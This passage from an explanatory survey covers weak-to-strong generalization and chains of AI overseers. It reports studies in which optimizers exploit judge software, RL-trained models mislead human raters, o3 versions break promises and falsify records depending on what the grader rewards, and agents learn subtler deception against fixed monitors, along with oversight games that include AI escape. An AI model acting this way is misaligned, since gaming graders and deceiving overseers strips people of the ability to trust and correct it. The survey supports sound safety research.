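An optimizer can also exploit the software around a judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system in which one model rated code from 1 to 5 and another rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, and the software recorded a 3 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the typical reference score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system accepted the rewrite as an improvement.

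Human judges are vulnerable too. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters approved more programs after the model was trained, although barely more were correct. The researchers also tested questions about long passages. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The training signal came from a reward model that had learned from the preferences of ordinary chatbot users.

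After training, the raters' approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the model's accuracy hardly changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 70.2% of its answers, up from 46.7%. The model had learned to select or invent evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions, although nobody had trained it to mislead people. A detector did no better than chance on this model, even though it had been almost perfect at spotting flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into another model.

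These raters had little time, and more time or better tools would probably have helped. But a better judge doesn't remove the incentive to exploit its remaining mistakes.

### Models that aim to please the grader

A model can exploit a judge without any general tendency to please judges. It might just have picked up a style that happens to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for a broader tendency called reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions.

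To tell them apart, the team at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed models' beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only the preferences, not how an AI behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The team did not use the simpler method of stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might have recognised the test.

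The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
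|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Once it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time. Anyone who tested only that copy would have thought it trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, also showed a much larger difference in the late version.

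The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices between the other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear in some evaluations and weak or uncertain in others, and the team doesn't know why.

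This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, though it comes from a single run without the safety training a released model would receive. Extra training may not solve the problem. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets full reward even on new and varied tasks, so training would not push it to change.

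The study didn't test these models as judges. But in a bootstrapping loop, a model like this could help oversee its successor, and its verdicts might be honest only when it expected the grader to reward honesty. People could confirm that it judged well on questions they could check and still not know how it would judge the rest.

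## Why a student can outdo its teacher, and by how much at most

Most of these loops need the student to become more accurate than its teacher, even though training rewards it for matching the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. A student that matched every label would only be as accurate as the teacher. To do better, it has to learn the teacher's correct answers while failing to copy many of its mistakes.

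### Mistakes that are hard to copy

Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative and is right 70% of the time. If its mistakes are random, about 70% of the positive reviews are labeled "positive", and nothing in a review predicts whether the teacher will mislabel it. The student's best guess for any positive review is therefore "positive", and with enough examples it could be right almost every time. But if the teacher's mistakes come from calling every long review negative, the student can learn that rule too.

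Burns and colleagues tested this with sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of mistakes. In one experiment, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it barely improved on the teacher. When the team instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the teacher's, the student did much better than its labels.

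In the most extreme test, the team made copying trivial by adding to every question a sentence that gave the teacher's answer and asked what the student thought. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

The mistakes of real weak models fall in between. Larger students repeated fewer of them than smaller students did, even though larger models should be better at fitting any set of labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting each other's errors when training data is limited. Their results may therefore be too optimistic, because a superhuman model trained on vast amounts of human writing would probably be very good at predicting human mistakes and could copy a human overseer much more easily.

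### How the gain fades during training

With unlimited data, a student trained only to fit its teacher's labels should end up imitating the teacher perfectly, with a PGR of zero. Real training stops long before that, but Burns and colleagues saw this imitation begin. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. The fall could not have come from memorising repeated examples, so the student must have been learning to imitate the teacher.

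On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment gave a median PGR 0.15 higher than training to the end. Finding that moment requires ground truth, as in the mathematics chains. The team also tried stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on a separate set of questions, but this gave only about a third of the benefit.

In ordinary training, students also often agreed with their teachers on many more answers than the teachers got right, so they must have repeated some of the teachers' mistakes. For example, if a teacher is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 80, at least 10 of their shared answers are wrong.

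### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues therefore changed the training target so that a student could keep its own answer when it was confident. They call this an auxiliary confidence loss. For a yes-or-no question, the new target mixes the teacher's label with the student's own answer, rounded to a firm yes or no:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's rounded answer

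Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 0.4. With α at 0.75, the value the team used for its largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student becomes slightly more confident. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so that the student can first learn the task from the teacher.

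With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. The student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, and late in training its accuracy fell less. In a few of the most successful cases, it agreed with the ground truth more often than with the labels it had trained on.

However, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it failed to help on some datasets. It also relied on knowing that about half of the correct answers were "yes", which the team used to set the cutoff for rounding. Because the method trains the student partly on its own verdicts, it can entrench the student's mistakes, just as self-judging does. When the teacher's answer was written into the question, average PGR with the confidence loss was only 0.046.

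Another option is to remove doubtful labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without training a filter on known answers:

1. The teacher answers each mathematics question ten times, and the researchers keep the question only if enough of the answers agree.
2. The student trains on the most common answers to these questions.
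3. The trained student answers the discarded questions, and the researchers keep the ones it answers consistently.
4. A fresh copy of the strong model trains on both sets.

When Llama 3 8B taught Llama 3 70B school mathematics, the student scored 75.2% with unfiltered labels, 80.3% with the teacher's filtered labels, and 81.5% after all four steps. PGR rose from 0.07 to 0.99 and then to 1.21, although the gap in scores between the teacher and a student trained on correct answers was less than six points.

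Those are the best scores among several filter settings, and an overseer without an answer key could not have picked the setting this way. A filter that is too strict makes the student worse. On a harder set of problems, strict filtering lowered the average difficulty of those kept from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Checking for consistency also can't catch mistakes that the teacher makes every time, which are the easiest for a student to learn.

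### A network simple enough to analyse

Nobody can calculate exactly what a large language model will learn from flawed labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that students still outdo their teachers in a much simpler model, a two-layer random feature network. The first layer computes a fixed set of random features of the input, and training changes only the second layer, which sets how much each feature contributes to the output. The student has many more features than the teacher.

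*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) gives formulas for the errors of the teacher and student networks when the student is infinitely wide. The target is the function that gives the correct output for every input, and a network's error is the average squared difference between its output and the target's. The target is scaled so that its average squared output is 1, so a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

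The teacher trains on ground truth until it can improve no further, so its error comes only from having too few features. Suppose its error is 0.2, and the target is a single pattern that the student learns at one speed. The teacher's output then has two parts:

- 0.8 times the target. The missing 0.2 contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the error.
- Stray patterns that have nothing to do with the target. These contribute the other 0.16.

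In general, a teacher with error E reproduces a fraction 1 − E of the target. Its error is the sum of E² from the missing part and E(1 − E) from the stray patterns.

The student starts by outputting zero and trains on the teacher's output. It learns each pattern at a different speed, and by time t it has learned this share of the pattern:

share learned = 1 − e^(−ψt)

Here ψ is the speed for that pattern. The student does better than the teacher if it learns the target quickly and the stray patterns slowly. In this invented example, the target's speed is 1 and the speed of the stray patterns is 0.05:

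| Training time | Share of the teacher's target pattern learned | Share of the stray patterns learned | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 5% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 86% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 99% | 22% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 100% | 63% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 0.20 |

At time 5, the student's error is a quarter of the teacher's. If training continues, the student also learns the stray patterns and ends up with the teacher's error of 0.2. Burns and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in performance in language models.

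### The square of the teacher's error

An ideal student would learn all of the target pattern in the labels and none of the stray patterns, but it would still have an error of 0.04 because the labels contain only 0.8 of the target. Oliveira and Paquette prove that, in their formulas, the student's error is never lower than the square of the teacher's error, whatever the target and the stopping time. They also show that a student with a single-pattern target can get within a constant factor of this lower bound if it stops training at the right time. Their formulas describe the typical behaviour of large networks and closely matched their simulations.

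Medvedev and colleagues prove a slightly lower floor that holds for any features, even if a particular teacher's mistakes happen to suit the student. Both floors are much kinder to good teachers than to bad ones:

| Teacher's error | Its square | Largest reduction in error, using the square | Floor for any features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 10% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 80% | 0.034 |
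| 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.009 |

This is discouraging for bootstrapping, since the weakest overseers need the most improvement and gain the least in proportion.

Many students can't reach the floor because most real targets combine several patterns, and the student may need to stop training early for one and late for another. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the teacher can learn both patterns in the target. But by the time the student has learned the weaker one, it has also copied some of the teacher's mistakes about the stronger one. As the networks grow, the student's error shrinks like the teacher's error to the power of 5/3, instead of the power of 2 needed to match the floor.

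If the teacher is too small to represent one of the patterns, the student can't recover that pattern. Oliveira and Paquette give an example in which the missing pattern is a tiny part of the target, so the teacher's error is small. The student can correct other errors in the labels, but the missing pattern limits it to a modest improvement, however long it trains. A low teacher error therefore doesn't guarantee that the student will improve much.

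### Why a chain can't square the error again

If one student can reduce an error of 0.2 to almost 0.04, it is tempting to think that the next could reduce 0.04 to 0.0016. Oliveira and Paquette don't discuss chains, but the answer follows from their formulas when all the students are very wide and share a kernel, meaning that they learn the same patterns at the same relative speeds:

1. The first student multiplies each pattern in the teacher's labels by its share learned, which is between 0 and 1.
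2. The second student learns from the first, so it multiplies each pattern by another number between 0 and 1.
3. The product of any number of these shares is also between 0 and 1. No student can therefore have more than 0.8 of the target, and its error is at least (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.

Each student only filters the original labels again. Most of the original teacher's error came from stray patterns, which a student can leave out. The second student can't square the first one's error, because almost all of that error comes from the missing part of the target, which no later student can learn.

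The example above confirms this. If every student stops at time 7, the error falls from 0.200 to 0.054 with the first student, 0.042 with the second and 0.041 with the third. The chain does slightly better than the best single student, which reaches about 0.050, because repeated filtering removes more of the stray patterns. The error then levels off just above 0.04. In a very long chain, it would slowly rise again, because each student also loses a little of the target.

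Students with different kernels could do somewhat better, because each might turn some of the stray output into something closer to the target. Medvedev and colleagues prove a floor for these chains too. In this kind of network, a student that starts from zero never produces a larger output than its labels, on average. The labels of a teacher with error E have an average squared size of 1 − E, but the target has a size of 1. The final student must therefore miss the target by at least the difference between the two sizes:

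error of the last student ≥ (1 − √(1 − E))²

A student's error cannot fall below about 0.011 if its teacher's error is 0.2, or about 0.47 if its teacher's error is 0.9. This floor is close to a quarter of the teacher's error squared when that error is small. It holds even for an endless chain of students with ideal features.

### How real models escape the floor

These bounds assume the students have learned nothing about the target at the start. A pretrained student may already have learned the part of the target missing from its teacher's labels. The bounds no longer apply if the student's output layer is pretrained, even when its features stay fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features, so the patterns and their speeds change during training. The models in a real chain also differ in size, and larger ones may have learned things in pretraining that smaller ones did not.

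How much a student can improve on its teacher also depends on the type of task. In the simple network, a teacher with an error of 0.9 reproduces only a tenth of the target. If its student dropped all the stray patterns, the student's output would be a tenth of the correct size, with an error of 0.81. But on a yes-or-no task where a positive output means yes, the same student would get every answer right, because its output would always have the right sign.

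Wu and Sahai studied a classification model in which the teacher's labels are barely better than random guesses. Depending on the conditions, a student trained on these labels may do no better than guessing or may become almost perfect. Even a very weak teacher can therefore produce a strong student if the correct pattern in its labels is faint but easy to separate from the mistakes.

The floor limits how much of the accuracy gain in a chain of language models can come from cleaning up labels, but not how accurate the chain could become. If a chain of real models keeps improving for many steps, the extra accuracy probably comes from the models' pretraining or from new ground truth.

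### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

An overseer without ground truth can't measure a student's error, but it can measure how much the student disagrees with its teacher. Charikar and colleagues linked the two in 2024. They call the average squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's labels the misfit. As Oliveira and Paquette summarise the result, under certain assumptions:

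student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

In the earlier example, the ideal student keeps 0.8 of the target and drops the stray patterns. The misfit is therefore 0.16, and the student's error is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04. A student that trains until it matches the teacher has zero misfit and the same error as the teacher, 0.20.

Disagreement is useful only when it comes from ignoring the teacher's mistakes. A student that has learned nothing and always outputs zero has a misfit of 0.8, far more than the ideal student, but its error is 1. The result rules out such a student by assuming, roughly, that the student fits the labels as well as its features allow and that those features could express the correct answer. An overseer of a superhuman system would have no way to check the second assumption, so it couldn't tell whether a large misfit meant the student had corrected many mistakes or misunderstood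 the task.

### Knowledge the student already has

Burns and colleagues also found some support for their assumption that weak labels draw out what the student already knows. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in a prompt as they did after full training on correct labels. Five examples can't teach a model much, so the models must already have had most of the skill.

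A more direct test used a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the right answer from a model's internal activations. Trained on correct labels, the probe averaged 72% accuracy on a selection of the language tasks, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct labels. When the team trained the model on weak labels first, a probe then trained on correct labels reached 78%. The weak labels had made the right answers easier to find in the activations, even though many of the labels were wrong. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the student's activations contained information that its answers didn't reflect.

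To rule out help from human answers in the pretraining data, the team also used image models that had learned from pictures without labels. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right 56.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on AlexNet's labels, using the larger image model's features, reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for one trained on correct labels. Training on the weak labels still made use of what the image model had learned, even though its pretraining data included no examples of people classifying pictures.

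*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a mathematical version of this idea, in which training can change the student's features. Pretraining has narrowed down where the relevant feature lies in the student's internal representation, and the teacher's labels then identify it. The number of examples the student needs depends on how many dimensions pretraining has left to search, and hardly at all on the size of the input. If the number of dimensions doubles, the student needs roughly 2.8 times as many examples.

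Under these assumptions, the student also keeps its other skills, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the correct reward for the task can damage closely related ones. But the theory only guarantees that the student's error on the task itself will be about as low as the teacher's. It therefore explains how a weak teacher can bring out a skill from relatively few examples, but doesn't prove that the student will be better at it than the teacher.

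### When more labels don't help

Even an unlimited supply of labels may not make up for their poor quality, as Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. In their theoretical model, a language model has several ways of answering a question and chooses among them according to the task it infers. Alignment changes how often it uses each one. The teacher's labels indicate which way of answering is wanted, but they also contain the teacher's bias.

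Training directly on these labels teaches the student some of that bias. Mixing in the strong model's original answers doesn't fix this, because those answers come from the wrong mixture of tasks. With more data, the student's estimate becomes more precise but still converges to the wrong answer.

Refinement, the method from the pirate experiment, has a different problem. The strong model has to work out the task from the teacher's flawed examples. Suppose it correctly infers "talk like a pirate" 90% of the time and otherwise answers in its usual style. About one in ten of its refined labels will then be in the wrong style, no matter how many it writes. A student trained on these labels may still be much better than its teacher, but it won't match a student trained on correct answers.

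Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that would reach the right answer in their theoretical model. It estimates how the teacher's labels mix different ways of answering, then undoes the mixture. It needs both the teacher's labels and the strong model's original answers, because neither contains enough information alone. They consider the procedure idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

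## How the risk of failure builds up along a chain of overseers

A chain of overseers can fail more abruptly than a student that learns from a few wrong labels, which usually ends up a little less accurate. If an overseer approves a model that is deceiving it, that model becomes the next overseer and can approve other deceptive models.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this risk in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They study nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger, untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Other dangerous technologies already have numerical safety standards. For example, US rules require a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year.

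### Oversight as a game between two players

The model treats each check as a game between an overseer and an adversary, the stronger system that is trying to get past it. (Engels and colleagues call them the Guard and the Houdini.) Both players have Elo ratings, the measure of playing strength used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the ratings:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

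Ratings measure strength on a logarithmic scale, so each 400 points of advantage multiplies the odds of winning by ten (*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, 2022). An overseer wins half its games against an equally rated adversary, 24% if it is rated 200 points lower, and 9.1% if it is rated 400 points lower.

Engels and colleagues used matches between all pairs of language models to calculate two task ratings per model for each game, one as an overseer and one as an adversary. Each model also has a general rating, which represents its overall ability and comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

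The next step is to link general ability to skill at a particular game. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so a slight improvement doesn't help. Above that level, its task rating rises with its general rating in a roughly straight line, until it plays as well as anyone can and the line goes flat again. The slope of the middle part is the number of task points a model gains for each extra point of general ability.

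Engels and colleagues tested this curve on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21. A model that has found this strategy gains nothing from being more intelligent. When language models wrote programs to play the game, their ratings were flat, then rose, then flattened again as expected, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

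### Multiplying the chances

Suppose the first overseer has a general rating of 1,000 and the final system has 1,400. The overseer can check the final system directly, or it can check a model rated 1,200, which then checks the final system. The two games are easier than the direct check, but the overseers have to win both, so their chances multiply:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both slopes are 1. Each extra point of general ability then adds one point to a model's rating as an overseer and one to its rating as an adversary. Let D be the final system's task rating minus the first overseer's. If n equal steps cover the 400-point gap, the overseer's disadvantage at each step is:

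disadvantage = D − 400 + 400/n

When D is 0, the first overseer and the final system are evenly matched, so a direct check succeeds half the time. With one model in between, each overseer is 200 points ahead of its opponent and wins about 76% of its games. The chance that both overseers win is 57.7%, so the chain is safer than the direct check.

| Steps | D = −400 | D = 0 | D = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
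| 1 | 90.9% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 93.2% | 52.0% | 1.7% |

In the first two columns, two steps are best. When D is 400, every intermediate overseer makes failure more likely.

### Why checking needs a head start

The columns differ because D determines how far ahead an overseer would be against an adversary of the same general ability. In the example, this head start is 400 − D points, so the overseer would be 400 points ahead when D is 0 and evenly matched when D is 400. The overseer's disadvantage at each step is the size of the step minus the head start.

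Without a head start, every overseer faces an opponent that is better at the game, however small the steps are, so its chance of winning is always below 50%. Each extra game adds another chance of losing.

Amplification relies on checking being easier than producing, and in this model a chain of overseers needs checking to be much easier. For a gap of 400 points, the formula implies that a second step helps only if an overseer would beat an equally capable adversary more than 73% of the time.

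Even with a very large head start, the best number of steps is limited, because an overseer has some chance of losing to an opponent barely stronger than itself. Engels and colleagues show that as the head start grows, the best number of steps approaches the general gap multiplied by ln(10)/400. This is one step for about every 174 points, or about nine steps for a gap of 1,500 points. If the whole gap is less than about 240 points, a direct check is always best.

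The risk also grows with the distance the chain has to cover. With a head start of 400 points and steps of 200, the chance of success is 57.7% over a distance of 400 points, 33.3% over 800 and 11.1% over 1,600. To succeed 99% of the time over 400 points, the overseers would need a head start of about 1,120 points, enough to lose to an equally capable adversary only about once in 630 games.

Engels and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict this: when D is held fixed, a larger general gap makes oversight easier. If the final system is much more capable than the first overseer and still no better at the game, checking must have a larger head start.

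When the slopes differ, the head start grows along the chain if overseers gain more skill than adversaries from each point of general ability. If adversaries gain more, it shrinks and may eventually disappear. The best game for an overseer is therefore one in which it starts well ahead and its skill rises steeply with general ability, while the adversary's stays flat.

If the adversary's line is completely flat, however, intermediate overseers are useless. The final system is no harder to catch than a weaker one, so the first overseer might as well check it directly. Intermediate overseers are also useless if the first overseer already plays as well as anyone can.

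### Four games between language models

Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games, using up to 14 language models as both overseers and adversaries:

- **Mafia:** Five villagers, the overseers, talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly working against them.
- **Debate:** A judge decides which of two debating models is defending the right answer.
- **Backdoor Code:** An overseer decides whether another model has hidden a flaw in a program.
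- **Wargames:** An overseer tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, while a third model narrates what happens.

The researchers measured only single games and did not run any chains. They used the fitted lines to calculate how well a chain would do with the best number of steps. The last column gives their estimates for a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Chance of success |
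|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Adversaries improve much faster than overseers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseers improve, adversaries stay about the same | 9.4% |

The slopes favour the overseer in every game except Backdoor Code, but three of the four estimated chances of success are below 14%. Wargames has the lowest, even though its slopes are favourable. Good slopes help later overseers, but they can't make up for a first overseer that starts too far behind the model it supervises.

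Debate does much better than the other three games, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites its success rate as the highest of the four. But a judge who guesses is right about half the time, so the estimate for debate is less than two percentage points better than chance. In the other games, players who act at random almost never win. A judge's victory also means less in debate, because it shows only that the judge chose the right answer to one question, not that a model is safe to use as the next overseer.

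Even the favourable slope in debate is hard to interpret. The game shown in the table uses questions about common misconceptions, and a more capable judge may already know more of the answers. Carro and colleagues argue that researchers need to know what judges believed before a debate to tell whether it helped. Engels and colleagues found similar slopes on two other sets of questions, including one about long passages that the judge couldn't see. On a fourth set, the judges' line was also mostly flat. Each set had only 20 questions.

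Other studies of social games are less encouraging than the Mafia slopes. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, simulated 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o. A detector trying to identify the mafia from the conversation did worse on these games than on 28 games between people. *WOLF* (2025) reviews several similar games in which models lied convincingly but were poor at spotting lies. These results are consistent with the slopes, because overseers can improve faster than adversaries and still be losing. They also fit the low estimate for Mafia fairly well.

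In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rose with the size of the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and a direct check was best for larger ones. Overseers begin with an advantage in this game, but adversaries improve faster as capability rises and eventually overtake them. After that, adding an intermediate overseer doesn't help, because it is also at a disadvantage.

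Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games could be used to estimate the chance that people lose control of a superintelligent AI, which they call the Compton constant. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have supported the first nuclear test after estimating that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was less than 3 in 100,000, though the story is probably untrue. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, has calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. The paper's four games can't support such a figure, because their estimates depend heavily on several doubtful assumptions.

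### Straight lines beyond the data

The general ratings of the models in the experiment ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points. No match had a gap of 400 points, so the estimates rely on extending the fitted lines beyond the data. Engels and colleagues also assume that the lines never flatten, although their own theory includes flat sections.

The estimate for Backdoor Code is probably too pessimistic. Even the strongest adversaries won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers. More capable models were no better at hiding a working flaw, and won more often because they were more likely to produce one. This advantage must stop growing once nearly all their flaws work, but the fitted line keeps rising.

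In the other games, extending the lines could make the estimates too optimistic. The slopes in these games favour overseers, and much of a chain's benefit comes from later overseers being better at the game. If overseers stop improving before adversaries do, the later steps will be more dangerous than estimated. The data don't show which side would stop improving first.

### When one failure is not the end

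The formula assumes that a single failure ruins the whole chain. That may be realistic if a deceptive model can permanently escape control. In other cases, people could discover the failure, retrain the model and repeat the step, so the assumption makes the estimates too pessimistic.

In the two-step example with D equal to 0, if people notice half of all failures in time and try again, each step's eventual success rate rises from 76% to 86%, and the chain's rises from 57.7% to 75%. Adding a third overseer, by contrast, lowers the chain's chance of success.

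The model also divides every chain into equal steps. When overseers gain skill faster than adversaries, starting with small steps and taking larger ones later might be better. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that empirical results like these still need a theory of how to allocate oversight.

Developers would have to repeat the process for new systems. Engels and colleagues point out that even a small risk adds up if each repetition could lead to a permanent loss of control. If the chance of failure is 10% each time, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven repetitions. At 1%, it falls below half after 69. The estimates for the four games cover only one repetition, so they are too optimistic as a guide to long-term safety.

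### Steps that affect each other

Multiplying the steps' chances of success is correct only if the steps are independent. Some kinds of dependence would make the chain safer than the formula implies. For example, if the same conditions make both steps easy or both hard, the overseers will tend to succeed or fail together. At the extreme, a chain of two steps that each succeed 76% of the time would also succeed 76% of the time.

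But a model can pass a check and still be a worse overseer than its rating suggests. It may be honest but have learned to overlook some of the mistakes that its own overseer overlooked. If this made the second overseer perform 100 rating points worse in the same example, the whole chain would succeed 48.6% of the time, slightly less than the 50% for a direct check.

Elo ratings also can't represent blind spots that two particular models share. Each overseer has a single rating based on its results against all opponents, so the formula gives it the same chance against any two equally rated adversaries. A developer would probably build a chain from closely related models, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors overlap substantially more when models come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. Each overseer in such a chain could therefore do worse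 against the model it oversees than their ratings predict.

Reading the models' internal activations may not solve this problem. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models judged the same claims and wrongly agreed on 13.3% of the false ones. Classifiers that read the models' activations reduced this to 9.1%. The classifiers were more accurate than the models' written answers, but their errors overlapped at least as much. The models in this study judged fixed claims, and the overlap may be greater when one model judges what another has written.

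Shared errors would also limit the benefit of using several overseers at each step, as with the panel of nine AI judges. Adding people to the panel may not fully solve this, because human researchers also share biases, as Bowkis and colleagues point out.

### Adversaries that were told to cheat

The adversaries in the four games were ordinary models instructed to play a role. Engels and colleagues would have liked to train models to behave adversarially, but they couldn't do this with the many proprietary models in the experiment. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that they left it out.

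A model told to deceive may be much less dangerous than one that has learned to deceive. In Wargames, models of all abilities used similar strategies, which may be why the stronger ones didn't win more often. An adversary that learned from its failures could find better strategies, and its win rate might then rise with its ability. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which studies deception in negotiations between unequal models, suggests that a larger gap in ability could also change how oversight fails.

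In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), an agent trained against a fixed overseer deceived less at first, but its rate of deception then rose sharply. The overseer still caught simple lies, while the agent had learned subtler ones. When the overseer was also updated during training, deception was still low at the end. This worked even with an overseer weaker than the agent, once the overseer had time to adapt.

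The estimates are therefore probably too optimistic for a fixed overseer facing an adversary that keeps learning. They could be too pessimistic if overseers learn as well, since the overseers in the four games had no special training either. But the updated overseer succeeded against the kinds of deception it was trained on, and a deceptive model might deceive only in situations that the training didn't cover.

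### What a chat rating measures

All the slopes use Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general ability. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the ratings, notes that they reflect users' subjective preferences and do not directly test ability. A model can gain points by writing in a style that people like, without becoming better at deceiving an overseer or catching an adversary.

Judging by the ratings, 400 points is also a large gap. In 2026, Arena, as the site is now called, rated Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and Mistral Small, a much smaller model from early 2025, at 1274, a gap of only 232 points. If the ratings measure ability well, developers could easily find an overseer less than 400 points behind a new system, so the estimates describe an unusually difficult case.

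But people may no longer be able to tell a very good answer from an even better one. Two models with similar ratings could then differ greatly in what they can do when an overseer isn't looking. The estimates would be too optimistic, because a small step on the chart could be a large jump in ability. This seems the more serious possibility for superhuman systems, since people's votes are least informative about answers they can't check.

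Any single rating may also be too crude. *SocialGym* (2026) rated language models on many kinds of social game and found that the overall ranking mostly reflected games with hidden roles. In one group of simpler games, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 came second and the 12-billion-parameter version came last. A developer who chose overseers by their overall rating could easily pick the wrong one for a particular task.

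### Giving the overseer an advantage

If the model is even roughly right, making checks easier is more valuable than adding overseers. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes one way to do this for AI agents that carry out tasks such as booking travel. A language model answers small factual questions, such as what the budget was and how much the agent spent. A program then applies logical rules to the answers and gives the verdict. The agent can't change the verdict by explaining itself, because the program uses only what the agent did and observed.

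The researchers tested this on agents that sometimes invented results when they failed at a task. Both the judges and the agents were Qwen2.5 models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Ordinary AI judges were right 78% to 85% of the time about the smallest agents, but only 62% to 71% about the largest. With the logical rules, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and even the smallest judge was right more than 90% of the time about the largest agents. In terms of the Elo model, the rules raised the overseer's starting rating and made the adversary's rating rise more slowly as it became more capable.

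The method did less well on other tasks. In a test of whether agents had followed users' requirements, Claude Opus 4.5 judged the largest Qwen agent correctly 64% of the time with the rules and 59% without them. The verdicts counted as correct came from a vote by three leading AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5, so they may contain mistakes that the judges share.

Most of the remaining errors arose when the language model turned a user's request into exact rules or when it extracted facts from the record of the agent's actions. The program can't correct either kind of mistake, so the advantage is likely to be greatest for tasks where people can specify exactly what counts as a violation, and smallest for open-ended work such as safety research.

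## What experiments with known answers can show about superhuman systems

Researchers can measure the gains from weak supervision because they have the correct answers. An overseer of a superhuman system wouldn't have them, so it matters how much the gains depend on them. The automated-researcher study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues is a useful case to examine because it reported one of the largest improvements over earlier methods.

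### From 0.23 to 0.97

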